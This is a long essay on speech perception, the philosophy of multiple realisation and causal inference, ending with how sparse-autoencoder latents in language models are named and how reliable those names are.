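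Kingston and colleagues compare this to telling a small blue disc from a small red one in a brief, faint flash. The task is easier if the blue disc has a blue-green ring around it and the red disc has a reddish-orange one. Swapping the rings would probably not help and might make the task harder.

Kingston and colleagues call the quality that results when cues merge an "intermediate perceptual property". It lies between the acoustic measurements and the phonological feature, and different mixtures of cues can produce the same amount of it. Diehl, Castleman and Kingston (1995), in *On the internal perceptual structure of phonological features*, describe the relation as many-to-one at each step, from cues to properties and from properties to the feature. This would help explain how listeners can give the same label to stops that differ physically. The cues' similar effects may add up wherever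 the listener represents the cues, and Kingston and colleagues do not think the brain has a separate level or mechanism for these properties.

#### Four sounds and six comparisons

To test the idea, one has to tell cues that merge from cues that listeners hear separately. Kingston and colleagues adapted a method that Garner had introduced in 1974. They synthesised sequences of a vowel, a stop and another vowel, and gave each of two cues two values, which makes four sounds. In the experiment on F1 and vibration, the four looked like this:

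| | Vibration lasts 10 ms into the closure | Vibration lasts 50 ms into the closure |
|---|---|---|
| F1 falls to 150 Hz at the closure | mixed | both cues suit /b/ |
| F1 falls to 400 Hz at the closure | both cues suit /p/ | mixed |

The four sounds made six pairs, and listeners worked on one pair at a time. On each trial they heard one of the two sounds, pressed one of two buttons to show which it was, and then saw a light over the correct button. They did 32 practice trials, followed by 80 or 96 that counted. The sounds were hard to tell apart, and all four belonged to a single phonological category, so listeners could not simply report whether they had heard a /b/ or a /p/.

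The important pairs are the two diagonals of the table. The matched pair consists of the sound whose cues both suit /b/ and the sound whose cues both suit /p/. The crossed pair consists of the two mixed sounds. Physically, the sounds in each pair differ by the same amounts, 40 ms of vibration and 250 Hz of F1. If listeners still find the matched pair easier to tell apart, the cues must be working together in perception.

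Percentages of correct answers are a poor measure of how different two sounds seem, because a listener may favour one button. Kingston and colleagues used the sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") from detection theory instead:

d′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

A hit is pressing button A for sound A, and a false alarm is pressing button A for sound B. The function *z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A listener with 69% hits and 31% false alarms scores about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A listener who cannot hear the difference has equal hit and false-alarm rates and scores zero, however strongly they prefer one button.

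We can read d′ as a distance and draw the four sounds as the corners of a shape. Let d₁ be the distance between two sounds that differ only in the first cue, and d₂ the distance for the second cue. If listeners hear the cues as separate qualities, the corners form a rectangle, and by Pythagoras both diagonals have the length

√(d₁² + d₂²)

With d₁ = d₂ = 1, listeners should score about 1.41 on the matched pair and 1.41 on the crossed pair. If the cues partly merge, the rectangle leans over into a parallelogram, and its diagonals become

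√(d₁² + d₂² ± 2d₁d₂ cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the sides. At 60 degrees, the matched pair would score 1.73 and the crossed pair 1. If the cues merged completely, the scores would be 2 and 0, because the differences would add up in one pair and cancel out in the other. Unequal diagonals are thus the sign of perceptual integration, the merging of two cues into one perceived quality. A researcher could apply the same design to a neural network, with distances between its activations in place of d′.

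#### What merged and what did not

Kingston and colleagues tested five pairs of cues, one pair in three experiments. They also ran some of the tests with non-speech sounds, which they made by removing all the formants except F1. These sounded something like two muted trumpet notes with a gap between them.

| Cues varied | Number of listeners | Pair that was easier to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| F1 and continued vibration | 18 speech, 10 non-speech | matched, in both |
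| f0 and continued vibration | 19 speech, 23 non-speech | matched, in both |
| f0 and F1 | 15 speech, 15 non-speech | crossed, in both |
| f0 and F1, two follow-ups | 23 and 20, speech | neither |
| f0 and closure length | 11, speech | neither |
| F1 and closure length | 11, speech | matched when f0 was high, crossed when f0 was low |

F1 and f0 each merged with continued vibration, and the evidence is strong (p = 0.001 for F1 and p < 0.001 for f0). The non-speech results went in the same direction. For f0, the matched pair had an even larger advantage in non-speech sounds than in speech, so the advantage cannot depend on hearing the sounds as consonants.

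F1 and f0 should also have merged with each other, since both add low-frequency energy. In the first experiment, the crossed pair was easier to tell apart (p = 0.023), the reverse of the prediction. The follow-ups found no difference in either direction, even when the second changed how the pitch moved after the closure. Kingston and colleagues conclude that listeners probably hear the two cues separately.

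Closure length did not merge consistently with F1 or f0. The auditory explanation predicts this, because a shorter silence adds no low-frequency energy. Yet in natural speech a short closure occurs with a low F1, a low f0 and continued vibration as regularly as those three occur with one another, so cues that reliably occur together need not merge. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the positive results, because a test with 11 listeners could easily miss a small difference. Kingston and colleagues also cannot explain why the result for F1 reversed with f0.

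Their appendix also shows that listeners' perception did not always fit a parallelogram. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equal, but in one set of sounds the d′ for the same 40 ms difference in closure length was 1.88 when F1 was low and 0.14 when F1 was high. Kingston and colleagues argue that such differences do not affect the comparison of the diagonals, and they may be right.

The failed prediction led them to redefine the property as whether low-frequency energy continues from the vowel into the closure, rather than how much of it there is. A low F1 or a low f0 makes the end of the vowel more like the vibration that follows, so each strengthens the impression of continuity. Without vibration in the closure, neither has anything to be continuous with, so there is no reason to expect F1 and f0 to merge on their own.

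Because they arrived at this definition after seeing the results, they cannot use the same results to test it. It does fit what Molis and Diehl found in 1996, when they strengthened the low frequencies of a vowel after a stop with a silent closure. They did this in two different ways, and neither made listeners more likely to hear the stop as voiced. The definition also brings the idea close to what Stevens and Blumstein proposed in 1981.

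Even if the new definition is right, [voice] would still depend on several perceived properties, though fewer than there are cues. Kingston and colleagues expect closure length to contribute to a different property, the ratio of consonant length to vowel length, and they say that more than one such property typically determines the value of a phonological feature.

Gestural theorists dispute that the non-speech results prove the effect is unrelated to the vocal tract. Carol Fowler argues that people hear sounds as coming from whatever made them. If the trumpet-like notes change the way a closing mouth would change them, listeners may attribute them to a device with the same physics and respond as they do to speech.

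Another finding fits Fowler's argument well. When low-frequency pulses fill part of the gap between two notes, the gap can sound shorter. In an earlier experiment, Kingston, Diehl and others found that this happens if F1 falls into the gap and rises out of it, but not if only f0 does. A closing mouth progressively filters out the higher frequencies, and a falling F1 resembles this effect. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance in a footnote and refer the reader to published arguments against Fowler. They have no explanation for why f0 merges with vibration in one task and makes no difference in the other.

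### Trading without merging

Listeners in the *rapid* and *rabid* experiment may have traded the cues against each other only when deciding which word they had heard. A doctor judging whether a patient is overweight similarly trades height against weight, accepting a higher weight in a taller person without confusing the two.

Suppose one listener hears F1 and vibration as two distinct qualities, scores each, and reports /b/ when the total is high enough. A second listener hears a single quality, to which both cues contribute, and reports /b/ when there is enough of it. When choosing between /b/ and /p/, both listeners will accept less vibration if F1 is lower, and their percentages of /b/ responses may be identical. They differ when telling similar sounds apart. The first listener does equally well on the matched and crossed pairs, while the second does better on the matched pair.

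In the geometric picture, merging changes the positions of the four sounds, and weighing changes the line a listener draws between "b" and "p". Kingston and colleagues point out that the two are independent. If the sounds form a rectangle, a slanting line produces trading and a vertical one does not. If they form a leaning parallelogram, the reverse can be true, so listeners may merge two cues and still show no trading. Labelling experiments therefore cannot distinguish merging from weighing, however many cues they combine.

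For English stops at the start of a word, listeners probably weigh the cues without merging them. The closure is usually silent there, so there is no low-frequency energy to continue into the vowel. Yet many experiments have found that for a given VOT, a lower F1 or f0 makes listeners more likely to report the voiced consonant. Kingston and colleagues suggest that listeners learn the connection from stops in the middle and at the end of words, where low-frequency energy can be continuous, and then apply it everywhere. They add that nobody had yet measured d′ for these combinations, so some merging remains possible.

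### Learned association

That suggestion incorporates much of the associative explanation, on which listeners learn whichever cues vary together in the speech around them. The explanation requires no special property of the ear or the larynx, and it can cover cues as different as pitch and the length of a silence. Toscano and McMurray's classifier identified English voiced and voiceless stops by combining cues, which shows that such information would be enough to tell them apart.

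The main objection to the associative explanation is the uneven pattern of merging. If covariation were enough, closure length should merge with F1, and F1 with f0. Kingston and colleagues therefore think their results count against this explanation.

The argument has a weak point, though, because Kingston and colleagues kept all four sounds within one category. A listener who has learned how cues vary among examples of /b/ might expect a low value on one cue to make up for a high value on another. Or, since careful speakers tend to exaggerate everything, the listener might expect both cues to be strong together. The researchers recognise both possibilities and reply that whichever is right should hold in all their experiments. But one pair of cues could follow the first pattern and another pair the second, and the researchers did not measure this in natural speech.

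An associationist could also say that learning affects only the decision, so we should not expect it to merge the cues. This would explain why cues trade at the start of words and why closure length stays separate. It would not explain why F1 and f0 merge with vibration. Nor would it explain the non-speech results, unless habits learned from consonants carry over to non-speech sounds.

Experiments with animals make it harder to attribute everything to experience of speech. In 1991 Keith Kluender tested how Japanese quail and people responded to VOT and F1. The phonetician José Benkí pointed out to Kingston and colleagues that the quail could not have learned how the two cues covary in speech, even if the people had. But the birds were sorting sounds into categories, so their responses do not show whether they merged the cues or weighed them separately.

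### Grouped by the grammar

Many phonologists think the best reason to group /b/, /d/ and /g/ together is that languages treat them alike. The English plural ending is pronounced [z] in *cabs*, *beds* and *bags* and [s] in *caps*, *bets* and *backs*. A rule can state this once for each group instead of once for each consonant. On this view, the sounds labelled "voiced" belong together because the same rules apply to them, whether or not they share a single property in how the larynx produces them or how the ear hears them.

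Keating takes this view without giving up on phonetics. *Phonetic and Phonological Representation of Stop Consonant Voicing* defines [voice] relatively, as more or less voicing along a scale with exactly three ordered categories. English /b/ and Spanish /b/ can fall into different categories and still each be the more voiced member of its pair. Keating uses the phonological feature to express that rules in different languages are equivalent, and the physical categories to describe the contrasts a language could have.

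*Radical substance-free phonology and feature learning* (Odden 2022) removes the phonetic definition completely. Odden's features are formal labels that a child works out from the rules of the language. Every sound needs a distinct combination of labels, and sounds that trigger or undergo a rule together must share a label. If the voiceless stops of a language behave as a group, the child sets up a feature for them, which a linguist may call [Voiceless]. Another language might need [Voice], and a third might need both. The names are arbitrary, and Odden considers the claim that all languages use [Voice] untenable.

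If labels come from rules in this way, some groups should make little phonetic sense. Jeff Mielke looked for such groups in a survey published in 2008. He collected 6,077 classes of sounds that take part in a sound pattern together, drawn from descriptions of more than 500 languages, and checked whether shared feature values could define each class in three well-known feature systems. The most successful system, from Chomsky and Halle's *The Sound Pattern of English*, covered about 71% of the classes. Nearly a quarter did not fit any of the three. Mielke concluded that learners create features rather than being born with them.

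The counts are less decisive than they look. Most of the classes fit a phonetic definition, which would be unlikely if phonetics played no part in forming them. Charles Reiss and Veno Volenec, who believe that features are innate, also object that Mielke has no theory of what counts as a rule. A rule may apply to a natural class but appear to apply to an unnatural one because an earlier rule has already changed some of the class's members. A list of the sounds that change would then misrepresent the rule.

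Reiss and Volenec argue that features are innate and have no phonetic content. In their view, features are symbols in the brain that the grammar manipulates regardless of what they stand for, much as a rule of logic applies whatever the sentences are about. A separate process converts each symbol into commands to the muscles. They also answer the objection that an innate set would have to be implausibly large. If each of 20 features can be plus or minus, they can define 2²⁰ speech sounds, or about a million. If a sound can also lack a value for a feature, the number rises to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

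Odden agrees with Reiss and Volenec that the grammar contains no phonetics and that children are born knowing what a rule and a feature are. They disagree about whether children are also born with particular features. Reiss and Volenec warn that without a universal set, papers about the same process in different languages are not about the same thing. For example, [voice] in Russian and [voice] in Hindi would share only a name. Odden could accept that, but it makes it harder to explain why pitch follows the label in both Spanish and English, because a purely formal definition doesn't require voiced sounds to have any cue in common.

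If the symbol for voicing is innate, a child still has to discover which of the many physical realisations of voicing belongs to it in the language being learned. Paul Boersma and colleagues think nobody has shown how a child could do this, and they propose that features emerge as the child connects sounds with meanings. They tested this idea on an artificial neural network that learned a toy language of five words, each a single vowel. The words for "egg" and "goat" had vowels of middle height, and their plurals had high vowels.

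The network learned to understand and produce all five words, and its middle layer developed patterns that some words shared. The patterns were most alike for words with the same F1 and grammatical number, such as the two plurals. Words that shared only a meaning also developed similar patterns. The patterns for "egg" and "eggs" were similar because of their shared meaning, since their vowels had neither formant in common. But both vowels are made at the front of the mouth, so a linguist who noticed the similarity might well have named the feature [front].

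## What "a single underlying cause" can mean

Phoneticians who trace voicing to the larynx and those who trace it to the ear are partly answering different questions. "A single underlying cause" could refer to how the cues to /b/ arise, what they act on inside the listener, or what they lead the listener to do. Similarly, "refusal has one cause" could mean that every refusal in a neural network starts in the same way, depends on the same direction, or has the same consequences.

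### One origin, one common internal variable, one effect

It helps to give the three claims separate names:

- One origin: the property always arises in the same way.
- One common internal variable: all the routes to an outcome pass through one quantity inside the system.
- One effect: every realisation of the property has the same consequences.

A common internal variable is always relative to an outcome, such as the word a listener reports. If someone could hold the variable fixed, changing the cues would no longer change that outcome. Similarly, different cues may have the same effect on one outcome and different effects on another.

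A speaker who intends to say *rabid* and not *rapid* produces as many as 16 acoustic differences, and the listener turns them back into one judgement:

one intention → many cues → one judgement

The left half looks like one origin and the right half looks like a shared internal variable, but each of the three claims can be true without the others.

If Lisker is right that one difference in how speakers control the larynx, combined with the movements of the mouth, produces most of the cues, then those cues have a common origin. They still affect listeners very differently. Adding vibration to Lisker's recording of *rapid* changed most listeners' answers, while shortening its closure changed hardly any.

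English /b/ has one effect but more than one origin. Lisker and Abramson's speaker TR started vocal fold vibration before the release and the others almost never did, but English listeners hear /b/ in both cases. This shared effect is limited to what English listeners hear. A Spanish listener who relied on VOT would hear TR's consonant as /b/ and the others' as /p/.

A common internal variable can exist without a common origin. In some of Lisker's edited recordings, the vibration came from one word and the rest of the sound from another, so no single movement of the larynx produced the combination. Listeners still settled on one word. If their answer depended only on that decision, the decision was a common internal variable.

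A single variable through which all the causes act is easy to find, because any system with one output has such a variable just before the output. For example, every cause of a language model's refusal acts through the words of the refusal. Finding a shared variable is more informative when it lies earlier in the causal chain. For voicing, Kingston and colleagues proposed one candidate, the continuation of low-frequency energy into the closure.

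Equal effects can also occur without a common internal variable. A listener who hears F1 and f0 as separate qualities might give them equal weight, so that lowering either one by a standard amount makes "b" more likely by the same amount. A common variable guarantees equal effects only on outcomes that the realisations affect solely through that variable. Lower pitch and longer vibration might contribute equally to hearing a /b/, but changing the pitch also affects the sentence's intonation.

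### The case for one mechanism per category

Some philosophers argue that a category with several mechanisms behind it is really several categories. The best-known version of this argument comes from a debate about pain. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain, but their brains are so different that they are unlikely to share one physical state that is pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and most took it to show that psychology cannot be reduced to the physical sciences. Kim (1992), however, concluded in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that if pain really has many different physical realisations, there can be no science of pain in general.

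Kim uses jade as a model. The name covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find that all are green, and then discover that all were jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore not projectible, meaning that the pieces already examined do not support a prediction about the next piece, which may be nephrite.

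*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) explains Kim's point with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. All of them also belong to the category "people with arthritis or lupus". If their recoveries confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone in this wider category, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, even though the records contain no data on those people.

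A category can be described with "or" and still support predictions. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet green African emeralds are good evidence that the others are green. According to Kim, this is because emeralds resemble one another in the way such predictions require, whereas the two kinds of jade do not.

Kim also has a more direct argument about causes. Together with the jade example, it gives us four premises:

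1. A category belongs in science only if it is projectible.
2. Observations project from one member to another only if the two have similar causal powers, meaning that they bring about similar things in similar conditions.
3. Each member has exactly the causal powers of the mechanism that realises the category in it.
4. Different mechanisms have different causal powers.

It follows that scientists should replace a category that has several mechanisms with several categories, one for each.

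Suppose, for example, that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim sees no reason to expect the same of Martians with differently wired brains, because it is true of us because of our wiring. There could still be a science of human pain, because of what Kim calls the "fortunate fact" that human bodies are so alike. Kim would also let us keep the *concept* of pain, as we keep the concept of jade, since people share criteria for using the word even if no single property in nature corresponds to it.

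Neuroscientists often follow a similar rule without stating it, as Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, points out. To control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons removed a structure called the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. The patient, known as H.M., could still learn new skills but could no longer retain new facts or events. Craver sets out the inference that researchers usually draw:

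1. Memory for skills and memory for facts can break down independently.
2. If two things can break down independently, they have distinct mechanisms.
3. Each instance of a natural kind (a category that reflects a real division in the world) has only one mechanism.
4. So the two are different kinds of memory.

Kim discusses mechanisms that differ from one animal to another, while a healthy human brain contains both of these memory mechanisms at once. Craver calls the second situation dissociable realisation. Voicing involves both situations, since Russian and German speakers produce /b/ at the start of a word in different ways, and a single English speaker may both open the glottis and tighten the vocal folds for one /p/. If Kim's argument and the neuroscientists' rule are both right, linguists might have to split [voice] by language and then again by action of the larynx.

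### Different mechanisms with the same effect

Economics seems to be full of counterexamples. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) considers Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If the law is true, it holds whether people pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Economists could use a separate category for each physical form of money, but Fodor argues that they would then lose the generalisations that economics exists to express.

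Fodor accepts that such laws have exceptions. Suppose the law is that S₁ brings about S₂, and S₁ can take the physical forms P₁, P₂ and P₃. P₁ and P₂ may each bring about S₂ through a separate physical law. If no physical law connects P₃ to S₂, cases of P₃ will be exceptions to the general law, even though no physical law has failed. These exceptions occur when S₁ takes a particular form, not at random, and people may not notice them until that form becomes common.

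Kim objects that Fodor treats the category and its realisations inconsistently. Fodor agrees that a list like "wampum or dollar bills or cheques" does not name a proper scientific category. Kim asks why "money" is any better, if a complete list would cover exactly the same possible cases. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes its title from a question Fodor asked when defending his view against Kim. Pointing to successful sciences doesn't answer Kim, because it doesn't explain why physically different things should behave alike.

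Block has a partial answer, which also undermines the premise that different mechanisms have different causal powers. Natural selection, learning and design can make different mechanisms behave the same way. For example, pens work on various principles, but their designers make sure that no pen dissolves in ink. Children learn fractions from different lessons and end up with much the same understanding.

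The laws of nature also limit the ways to build a complicated device. Eyes evolved more than once, and each time they needed a transparent material to let light reach a sensitive surface. Block calls this limit the Disney Principle because teacups can think in Disney films but not in reality.

Two mechanisms can therefore agree on some effects and differ on others. Block concludes that a category's projectibility is a matter of degree and depends on the property one wants to project. One of Block's examples is Roger Shepard's work on generalisation. For both pigeons looking at colours and people listening to Morse code, the chance of treating a new stimulus like an old one falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. Block would expect the same curve in the next evolved creature tested.

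By contrast, some pilots in unpressurised planes during the Second World War felt pain from old dental work done without local anaesthetic. Block regards this as a peculiarity of how humans realise pain, and would not expect to find it in a creature whose pain is realised differently.

[voice] also supports generalizations about some properties but not others. For example, a finding about pitch after Spanish /b/ carries over to English, but one about how slow speech affects French /b/ does not.

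Training a neural network resembles selection in this respect. It adjusts the network to give the right outputs on the training examples, so we should expect different mechanisms inside the network to agree on those examples. We have much less reason to expect them to agree on unfamiliar inputs. Even for evolution, Block admits that nobody knows how strong the constraints are, and warns that it is easy to invent stories about what selection favours. For example, pain might distract an animal so that it attends to an injury, but someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle is better off ignoring the pain.

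#### When to split a category

Craver also rejects the splitting rule as a general principle. A person's two kidneys can fail independently, but both do the same kind of filtering. Craver thinks a category should be split only if the mechanisms also differ in their history or in how they interact with their surroundings. Skill memory and fact memory meet this condition, since different experiences create them and they play different parts in a person's life.

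Craver thinks the rule doesn't apply to complex objects. Mice contain countless mechanisms, but biologists still treat them as one kind of thing. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran called the self an illusion, partly because separate brain systems recognise objects and guide the hand towards them. Craver replies that a self is more like a mouse than like a memory, so it can have many mechanisms. The rule could still split [voice] and refusal, because [voice] is a property and refusal is an activity.

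Researchers can also miscount mechanisms. Craver mentions David Plaut's argument that damage can disrupt two categories of memory independently even when they share one neural network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions downstream, so its effect doesn't measure what the silenced region does. In language models, later components can partly compensate when researchers switch off attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

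Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds makes the number of mechanisms less important. For Boyd, a kind can be a cluster of properties that one or more mechanisms tend to keep together. He calls these homeostatic property clusters, and a member need not have every property. [voice] fits this description well, since a /b/ can lose one of its usual cues and still be a /b/. The larynx, the ear and learning could all help to maintain the cluster.

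*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) applies the same idea to medicine. A disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together because of the underlying disease process, which the paper argues is a mechanism.

Boyd's account still requires someone to decide which mechanisms belong together, and Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that this decision is partly conventional. Opening the glottis and tightening the vocal folds use different muscles, so we could count them as two mechanisms, but both stop vibration during a /p/, so we could also count them as one. We therefore can't use the rule "one category per mechanism" to determine the number of categories until we choose a level of detail.

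The same choice arises in neural networks. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall steps of a circuit stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even when the components that carried them out changed.

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) go further and reject the requirement that every kind be a cluster sustained by mechanisms. They argue that many categories in successful sciences do not meet this requirement, and that it also admits categories scientists do not recognise.

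We can accept Kim's premises that a scientific category must be projectible and that each member gets its causal powers from its own mechanism. But his argument fails because different mechanisms can have the same effect on the outcome we care about. We need to split the category for that purpose only if their effects differ, in which case Kim's warning about jade applies in full.

### Interventions that do not specify what to change

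This suggests a causal criterion. A label is fit for intervention on an outcome if every realisation under it has the same effect on that outcome. For realisations r₁, r₂ and so on, and an outcome Y, we can write this as

E[Y | do(r₁)] = E[Y | do(r₂)] = …

Here do(r) means that someone brings about realisation r rather than finding it already there, and E is the average result. In practice, small differences may not matter, and how small they must be depends on the decision.

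Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show what can go wrong when a label fails this criterion. In their invented example, total cholesterol has two components. HDL tends to prevent heart disease, and LDL tends to cause it. Each can be low or high, and if only one of them is high, the total is medium. They give two versions of the risks:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease, version 1 | Risk of heart disease, version 2 |
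|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% | 10% |
| high | low | medium | 10% | 30% |
| low | high | medium | 80% | 30% |
| high | high | high | 30% | 80% |

In version 1, a doctor who brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium may leave the patient with a risk of 10% or 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation, because setting total cholesterol does not determine the levels of HDL and LDL.

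Observing people who already have medium cholesterol would not help the doctor much. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which gives a risk of about 61% among people with a medium total and 48% in the whole population. The intervention could therefore make an average person much safer or put them in much greater danger.

A randomised trial could conceal the problem. If the drug tested produced high HDL and low LDL, the results would show a risk of 10%, but not that another drug could reach the same total cholesterol with a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines consider three better answers: give both possible risks, estimate how likely each combination is, or say "can't tell".

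In version 2, both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 30%, so the label meets the criterion for heart disease. But it can fail for another outcome. Spirtes and Scheines include a second disease that affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL, so setting total cholesterol to medium has an ambiguous effect on that disease.

The second disease can also help researchers who cannot measure HDL and LDL. In version 1, people with medium total cholesterol who have this disease probably have high HDL, and therefore a lower risk of heart disease. In version 2, once we know a person's total cholesterol, the second disease gives no further information about heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines could use patterns like this to recover the effect of total cholesterol in version 2, but they had not found a method that works in every case.

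The exact match in version 2 is unusual, because it holds only for particular values of the risks. Standard methods of causal inference assume that such matches do not happen, and Spirtes and Scheines have to relax this assumption. In a real system, we would want to know what keeps the effects equal. A common internal variable would keep them equal if every realisation sets it to the same value and affects the outcome only through it. Selection or design could also produce a match, at least for the outcomes that were selected or designed for.

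The instruction "make this consonant voiceless" is also ambiguous. It could mean removing the vibration from the *b* in *rabid*, which hardly changed what Lisker's listeners heard, or also lengthening the closure, which changed most of their answers.

#### How the mix changes the average

If a label has realisations with different effects, its average effect depends on how common each one is. Suppose a named feature in a neural network has two realisations. Strengthening realisation A raises a score by 0.5, and strengthening realisation B lowers it by 0.1. If A makes up a share *p* of the cases, the average effect is

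0.5*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*)

| Share of A | Share of B | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.40 − 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.10 − 0.08 | 0.02 |

Neither mechanism has changed between the two rows, but someone who measured 0.38 during testing and 0.02 in use might conclude that the feature had almost stopped working. If A's share fell below one sixth, the average would become negative, and an intervention that used to help would do harm.

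A larger test with the original mix would only give a more precise estimate of 0.38, which is not the effect in any individual case. A single mechanism with an effect of 0.38 would give the same average, so we cannot tell from the average alone how many mechanisms there are. Hu and colleagues similarly point out that an intervention on a neural network can show that a component matters and still be compatible with several accounts of what it does.

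### What four uses of a label require

To describe things, people need only criteria they can apply consistently. A jeweller can call a stone "jade" without knowing which mineral it is, and a linguist can use [voice] to state when the English plural is [z] without settling how speakers produce it. In neither example do all the cases given the same label need to share an origin, an internal variable or an effect.

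Prediction in familiar conditions also requires a stable connection between the label and the outcome. A label with several underlying mechanisms can still predict the outcome as long as their proportions stay roughly the same. In version 1 of the cholesterol example, 61% is a good estimate of the risk for a new person with medium cholesterol from the same population, though it is wrong for both underlying combinations. If the proportions change, the estimate can become wrong even if the label looks the same.

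A detector used for monitoring in new conditions has to recognise every realisation that might occur. A voicing detector built for Spanish that responds to vibration before the release would have caught every /b/ from Lisker and Abramson's Spanish speakers but missed most of those from their English speakers. English listeners hear /b/ with or without that vibration, but this shared effect would not have helped the detector. It would need to measure an internal variable common to all the realisations, or use a separate test for each. A common origin would help only if the detector could measure the origin itself or something that always follows from it.

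A monitor for a neural network must also read information that the network uses, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from information that is only present in the network. Otherwise, the network's behaviour could change in new conditions while the monitor's reading stays the same.

Intervening through a label requires its realisations to have equal effects on every outcome that matters, including side effects. If the label is too broad for that, one can still intervene on a specific realisation. For example, a doctor who cannot rely on "total cholesterol" can prescribe a drug that lowers LDL. Equal effects do not strictly require one origin or a common internal variable. But if researchers cannot explain why the realisations they have tested have equal effects, they have little basis for assuming the same of an untested one.

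## How directions and units in a network get human names

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing language models' internals, labels one feature of Llama 3.1 "references to coffee", but the feature also responds to *coffin*. A language model wrote the label after reading passages that activated the feature. People cannot name every feature by hand, because one set of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 has about 32,000 features in each of 32 layers.

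Researchers often call the units of an SAE latents. The word is useful here because it leaves open whether a unit matches the name researchers give it.

### From text to a name

A researcher first chooses the number of latents and the size of the penalty λ, then trains the SAE on activations from one place in the network. Even if the latents add up to a good copy of the activations, they may not mean anything. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, and one could rebuild different words from them, but a shared strip would reflect the font and page layout rather than what the words mean.

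Next, a program runs a large amount of text through the network and keeps passages that activate the latent, usually those that activate it most. These passages show what the latent responds to strongly in that text, and researchers assume that the same description covers weaker responses and other kinds of text. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) quote a warning from researchers at Anthropic that the low activations may have several hidden meanings.

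A person or a language model then reads the passages and proposes a name, and different readers can propose different names. Grindrod discusses a latent in a small model that responds to *growing* in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator grows grim about the mouth. A person had named it "Physical/human-body-related verbs", and a language model had described it as responding to physical actions that involve force or effort. Grindrod read the passages and thought it responded to verbs used with parts of the body, as in "her nostrils flared". All three descriptions fit many of the same passages, but only some predict a response to *she pushed the car*.

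### Scoring a name

To check a name, researchers give it to a second language model and ask what the latent will do on other passages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied four scores of this kind:

| Score | What the scoring model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the latent's activity on each token (a word or piece of a word) | correlation with the real activity |
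| Detection | decides whether a passage activates the latent | how well it separates activating passages from random ones |
| Fuzzing | decides whether marked tokens fit the name | how well it separates correct marks from incorrect ones |
| Purity | grades how well passages fit the name | whether the latent is most active on the passages that fit |

Names usually do better than chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, while names for an SAE with random weights scored about 0.55 on both in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). When the scoring model in the multilingual study predicted that a latent was active, it was correct 85% of the time. But it identified only 64% of the cases in which the latent was active, so more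 than a third of the activity fell outside the name as the model applied it.

A single name can also score well on one test and poorly on another. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, one latent's name scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It described the right kind of token but was too vague about the surrounding text, so the scoring model could approve the marked tokens without recognising which passages activated the latent.

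van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a latent would get a similar score if someone repeated the procedure. They took about 250 latents from each of two models and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. This share is 1 if each latent always gets the same score, and about 0 if the scores say nothing stable about individual latents. For simulation, it was −0.02 in one model and −0.05 in the other when they merely drew a new random sample of activating passages. Rewording the names mattered much less (0.86 and 0.93). Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed (0.24 and 0.27). Averages over many latents were steadier, but someone who wants to monitor one particular latent needs to know how good *its* name is.

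Some tests can also be passed without reading the name. Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for the model GPT-2 small use 17-token passages, and Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the latent peaked on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating passages. A rule that ignores the name and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979 over 500 random latents, while language models that had read the names scored 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. When the least certain marks were placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models.

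The language models probably did not rely on this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested the names on passages cut at random points, where the shortcut does not work. A commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when Chen gave it the right names, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the names among the latents. The names help predict activity, but they leave most of its variation unexplained.

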